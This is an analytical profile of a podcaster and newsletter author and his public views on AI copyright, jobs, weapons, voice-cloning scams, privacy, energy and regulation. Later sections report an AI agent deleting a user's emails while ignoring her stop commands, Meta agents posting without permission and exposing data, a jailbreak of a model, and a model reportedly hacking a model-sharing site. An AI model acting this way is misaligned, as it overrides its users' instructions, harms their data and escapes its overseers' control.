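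Schafer published 25 issues of the AI Box newsletter that summer, between 16 June and 18 August, mostly short roundups of funding, new models and company disputes. On 26 October, the 18 August issue was still the latest in the archive. He may have moved his readers to AI Chat Daily, which his podcasts were already promoting, or paused the newsletter, as Selfpause's had been paused for 22 months.

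## What he has said about AI's benefits, risks and regulation

Schafer's fullest public explanation of his views on AI was in a 2024 interview with The Curious Advantage. In about 50 minutes he discussed copyright, jobs, weapons, scams, privacy and energy, usually giving reasons for his views. The show's transcript was generated by machine and at one point misspells AI Box as "AIVox", so it is more reliable for his arguments than for his exact words.

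Most of the evidence for 2025 and 2026 is episode notes and newsletter headlines, which show what he covered more clearly than what he thought. He uses ChatGPT for the notes, so a strong phrase in them may not be his own.

### Training data and copyright

The hosts asked Schafer about the suggestion that OpenAI had trained its video generator, Sora, on YouTube videos. He said he favored letting developers train on existing work because, as a consumer, he loved how good Sora and ChatGPT were getting and didn't want anything to slow them down or make them worse. He knew most people disagreed. He expected regulation and lawsuits to settle the matter, probably through licensing deals and perhaps with a way for creators to opt out.

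He added that he had no direct financial reason to think this, although he was building AI Box on other companies' models and would gain if they improved.

The creators' best reply is that a consumer's enjoyment does not determine what a developer owes the people whose work it used. Listeners would enjoy free concerts too, but that would not mean musicians should go unpaid. The consumer argument can also favor the creators, because if generated songs reduce musicians' income, fewer people will make new music for listeners and for training future models.

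In February 2025, a thousand UK artists made a version of this case by releasing a silent album, which Schafer and McCauley discussed in an *AI Hustle* episode dated 1 March. According to the notes in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI Hustle*, the artists objected to copyright laws that let AI companies use their music without compensation. The UK government had only proposed such a law, and the proposal included an opt-out, one of the compromises Schafer had suggested in 2024. Many artists disliked the opt-out because each of them would have to find and refuse the companies using their work. The notes describe the artists' difficulties sympathetically but don't include either host's opinion.

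A year later, the AI company Anthropic made a similar complaint, accusing Chinese labs of training their models on the output of its model Claude, a technique called distillation. Schafer and McCauley discussed the accusation on 3 March 2026. Schafer's consumer argument would seem to favor the Chinese labs too, since copying can give people good models at lower prices. The description of open-source models as an affordable alternative in the notes on Audible is consistent with this, but the question in one chapter title is whether those models are a threat or an opportunity.

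### Skilled workers and jobs

Schafer thought that people who feared AI would replace everyone were overlooking how much it helps those who are already good at something. He cited Benjamin Pierson, AI Box's technology chief, who said AI made him ten times faster. Pierson could ask for specific code that Schafer would not have known to request. Schafer also described a videographer who spent four hours editing each episode until he learned about AutoPod, which did the job in about two minutes.

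Both men already had skills and work, unlike somebody starting out. Junior programmers and assistant editors often learn by doing routine tasks, which are the easiest to hand to AI. A company whose senior developer has become ten times faster may also not hire a junior. Schafer also argued that AI lets anyone become a filmmaker, musician or author. That helps beginners make things, but doesn't guarantee that they will be paid.

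Some evidence supports his calmer view. Best Practice AI's *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026), a daily news roundup, reported in March that thousands of chief executives had seen no effect from AI on employment or output. But a company can keep its headcount steady while hiring fewer beginners, so this finding is less reassuring for young workers than for established ones.

His shows have also covered job losses. In an episode dated 24 May 2025, he and McCauley discussed the language-learning company Duolingo's plan to replace human contractors with AI. The notes in MyPodcastData include concerns about quality and hiring. On 16 March 2026, *AI Chat* covered possible layoffs of 20 percent at Meta. The notes on Audible link the layoffs to a broader restructuring of the tech workforce "driven by AI", and according to them, Meta would use the savings to fund its AI spending. Layoffs would count against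 what Schafer said in 2024 only if AI took over the work, not if they were made to pay for AI.

### Weapons

When a host brought up intelligent minefields, Schafer gave the example of a drone that finds and shoots the enemy by itself. He called the idea horrifying, but thought that in a way his own side had to build such weapons because he expected foreign adversaries to build them anyway.

This is the usual argument for an arms race, and each side can make it about the other. It supports developing the technology but leaves open how an army should use it. A government could accept everything Schafer said and still require a person to approve each shot, or seek a treaty that also binds its rivals. He did not discuss either option.

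### Scams, fakes and leaked data

Schafer was more worried about voice cloning. He told the hosts that he could take snippets of their voices from their own podcast, clone them and call their relatives. In his example, the caller would use the voice of Paul Ashcroft, one of the three hosts, and claim to be stuck at a gas station and need $50 or $1,000 by PayPal. Schafer wanted everyone to talk about this, especially with parents and grandparents. This is sensible advice because families who have discussed the scam are more likely to hang up and call back on a number they know.

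Schafer expected AI-written text to remain hard to detect. OpenAI had withdrawn its detector, and he called the contest between writers and detectors a permanent game of cat and mouse. When Google was discouraging AI-generated content, he used tools in his marketing work that reworded AI text to make it undetectable. He was undecided about ChatGPT in schools and asked the hosts whether it was simply a new kind of calculator. His newsletter of 29 July 2026 was headlined "How Googles AI Detection Breaks".

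Schafer was close to giving up on privacy. The day before the interview, his mortgage company had written to say it had leaked his data. He could not have gotten a mortgage without providing his Social Security number, and he concluded that most people's data had already leaked or would leak whatever they did.

His frustration is easy to understand, but the example has limited relevance to chatbots. He had to give the lender his data, while people can often choose what they type into a chatbot. Even if someone's address has already leaked, it can still harm them to leak something new, such as a conversation about panic attacks with Selfpause's AI coach.

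Schafer accepted that companies could not simply be fatalistic about data security. He recommended that they buy ChatGPT's enterprise plan, which he said would run on their own servers and keep their data in-house. But ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI's main privacy promise was not to train on customers' data by default. A company that followed his advice without checking would have sent confidential material to OpenAI while believing that the material stayed in-house.

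### Electricity for AI

Schafer wanted to address AI's energy use with more nuclear power and less wasteful computing. He said fusion still needed breakthroughs in physics, but ordinary nuclear plants already worked and could supply enough power if legislation, education and safety measures allowed it. He also criticized OpenAI for taking $10 billion from Microsoft and buying as many Nvidia chips as it could, when other companies had found ways to train models with a tenth of the computing power.

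More efficient training saves energy on each model, but lower costs also encourage companies to train more models and more people to use them. Schafer expected AI to be embedded in everything. His newsletter headlines from August 2026 include a $500 billion expansion of computing capacity and a $600 billion "AI factory" in Ohio for OpenAI, both backed by Nvidia. The industry was still planning to use far more power despite any savings from efficiency.

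### The forecast of films to order

Schafer predicted that viewers would order their own films and shows. A subscriber would open a streaming service, ask for an action movie with Chris Pratt on a tropical island, and watch it. Fans of *The Office* could order another season. He had no doubt that if Netflix didn't offer this, a competitor would, and that the competitor would kill Netflix.

He expected Pratt, and perhaps the place where the film was set, to receive a royalty. So he assumed people would be paid when a film used their likeness, though he was happy for developers to train on existing work without waiting for licensing deals. He also thought people who ordered exactly the content they wanted might hear fewer opinions they disagreed with, a problem he thought social media algorithms were already causing.

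Schafer was right that AI video would become a major area. In October 2025, he and McCauley covered Sora 2, whose "Cameo" feature let users put their own likeness into generated videos. This feature was a small part of what he had described. According to Best Practice AI, OpenAI abandoned the Sora app in March 2026 to concentrate on its core business.

As of late 2026, no major streaming service appears to let subscribers order a full-length film with a star of their choice. Schafer gave no deadline, so his forecast could still come true. But OpenAI retreated despite having a leading video model and a huge audience, which suggests that the business is harder than he made it sound.

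On 17 March 2026, *AI Chat* covered a call by US senators to shut down Seedance, a video app from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The episode's title begins "Senators Say 'Shut AI Down'", but the demand in its chapter list is only to shut down Seedance.

### The deleted inbox and Meta's rogue agents

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, the field of making AI systems do what people intend. According to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent ignored her commands to stop, and she had to intervene physically. 404 Media reported in *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* that she called the incident a "rookie mistake".

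Schafer and McCauley discussed the incident in *OpenClaw AI Deletes User's Inbox*, an episode that Audible dates to 9 March. Their notes describe the loss of an "entire email inbox", which is more than the OECD reported. The notes also call Yue a Meta AI researcher without mentioning that she works on alignment. That was the most striking part of the story, because her job is to work on controlling AI and she had lost control of an agent on her own account.

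The notes present the incident mainly as a lesson for users. They preview practical uses of OpenClaw for businesses and creative projects, and advice on preventing data loss. This suggests the hosts thought the agent was still worth using, with more care.

Ten days later, *AI Chat* covered Meta again. One of the company's agents had posted a response without permission, and unauthorized engineers could see company and user data for two hours, according to Memorandum, a newsletter summarizing a TechCrunch report. Schafer put "Rogue AI Agents" in the episode's title, but the chapter on them lasts just over a minute, and the notes list the subject with no opinion on it.

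### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the public lost access within days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traced the takedown to an urgent report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, that set off a scramble in the White House. The problem was a cybersecurity-related jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted its restrictions, and the model returned the next day.

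Schafer's newsletter of 16 June reported Amazon's role, and two days later he and McCauley devoted a 13-minute episode to the ban. The longest chapter of *Anthropic's Fable 5* (AI Hustle, 2026) runs more than five minutes and covers security and the government's involvement. The full title, published 12 days before the government reversed course, describes the affair as a "Downward Spiral".

By 13 July Fable had been back for almost two weeks, and Schafer's newsletter ran the headline "Anthropic Fable 5 Drama". Neither that headline nor the notes to the June episode give his opinion on whether the government was right to step in. By contrast, Kahn (2026) called US AI policy "still a mess" in the headline of *Anthropic's Fable model is back*. Schafer had a business reason to care, because the government had just shown it could take away a model AI Box might want to offer.

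He also sometimes left regulation out of his headlines. On 26 June, he announced that OpenAI had shipped GPT-5.6 in three versions and undercut Claude on price. The government had restricted access to that model too, and on 9 July his newsletter reported that OpenAI had cleared it for public release.

McCauley may have disagreed with him about any of this. The notes to their episodes on the silent album, the inbox and Fable record no argument between them, but the notes rarely separate one host's views from the other's.

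### Regulation and AI safety

The strongest call for regulation in Schafer's episode notes is from 26 April 2025, when he and McCauley discussed OpenAI's rumored plans for a social network. The notes mention "the urgent need for AI safety standards and legislation" but do not propose a particular law. In 2024 he had expected regulation of training data but had not campaigned for it. The stronger wording may show that his views had hardened, or it may only be ChatGPT's phrasing.

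Other notes from that spring are more specific about the harms. An episode about talking video characters from the chatbot company Character AI covers deepfakes, the need for strong parental controls, and ways for influencers to make money from the product. The notes on TikTok's tool for animating photos call for safety and ethical guidelines, then recommend adopting the tool early to get more attention.

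Schafer does not appear to have discussed how to align advanced AI, humans losing control of it or human extinction in his interviews, episode notes or newsletter headlines. The closest he came in the 2024 interview was to say that he looked forward to robots that could wash dishes, do laundry and paint a house, and that science fiction films had already shown some of the dangers.

His newsletter did report events that people who worry about these risks would take seriously. On 6 August 2026, it covered a company spending more than $100 million on chips to pursue "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI. On 18 August, it reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training after a model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It's unclear from the headlines whether these events alarmed him. He may have said so on air, since his notes usually summarize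 10 or 15 minutes of talk in only a few lines.
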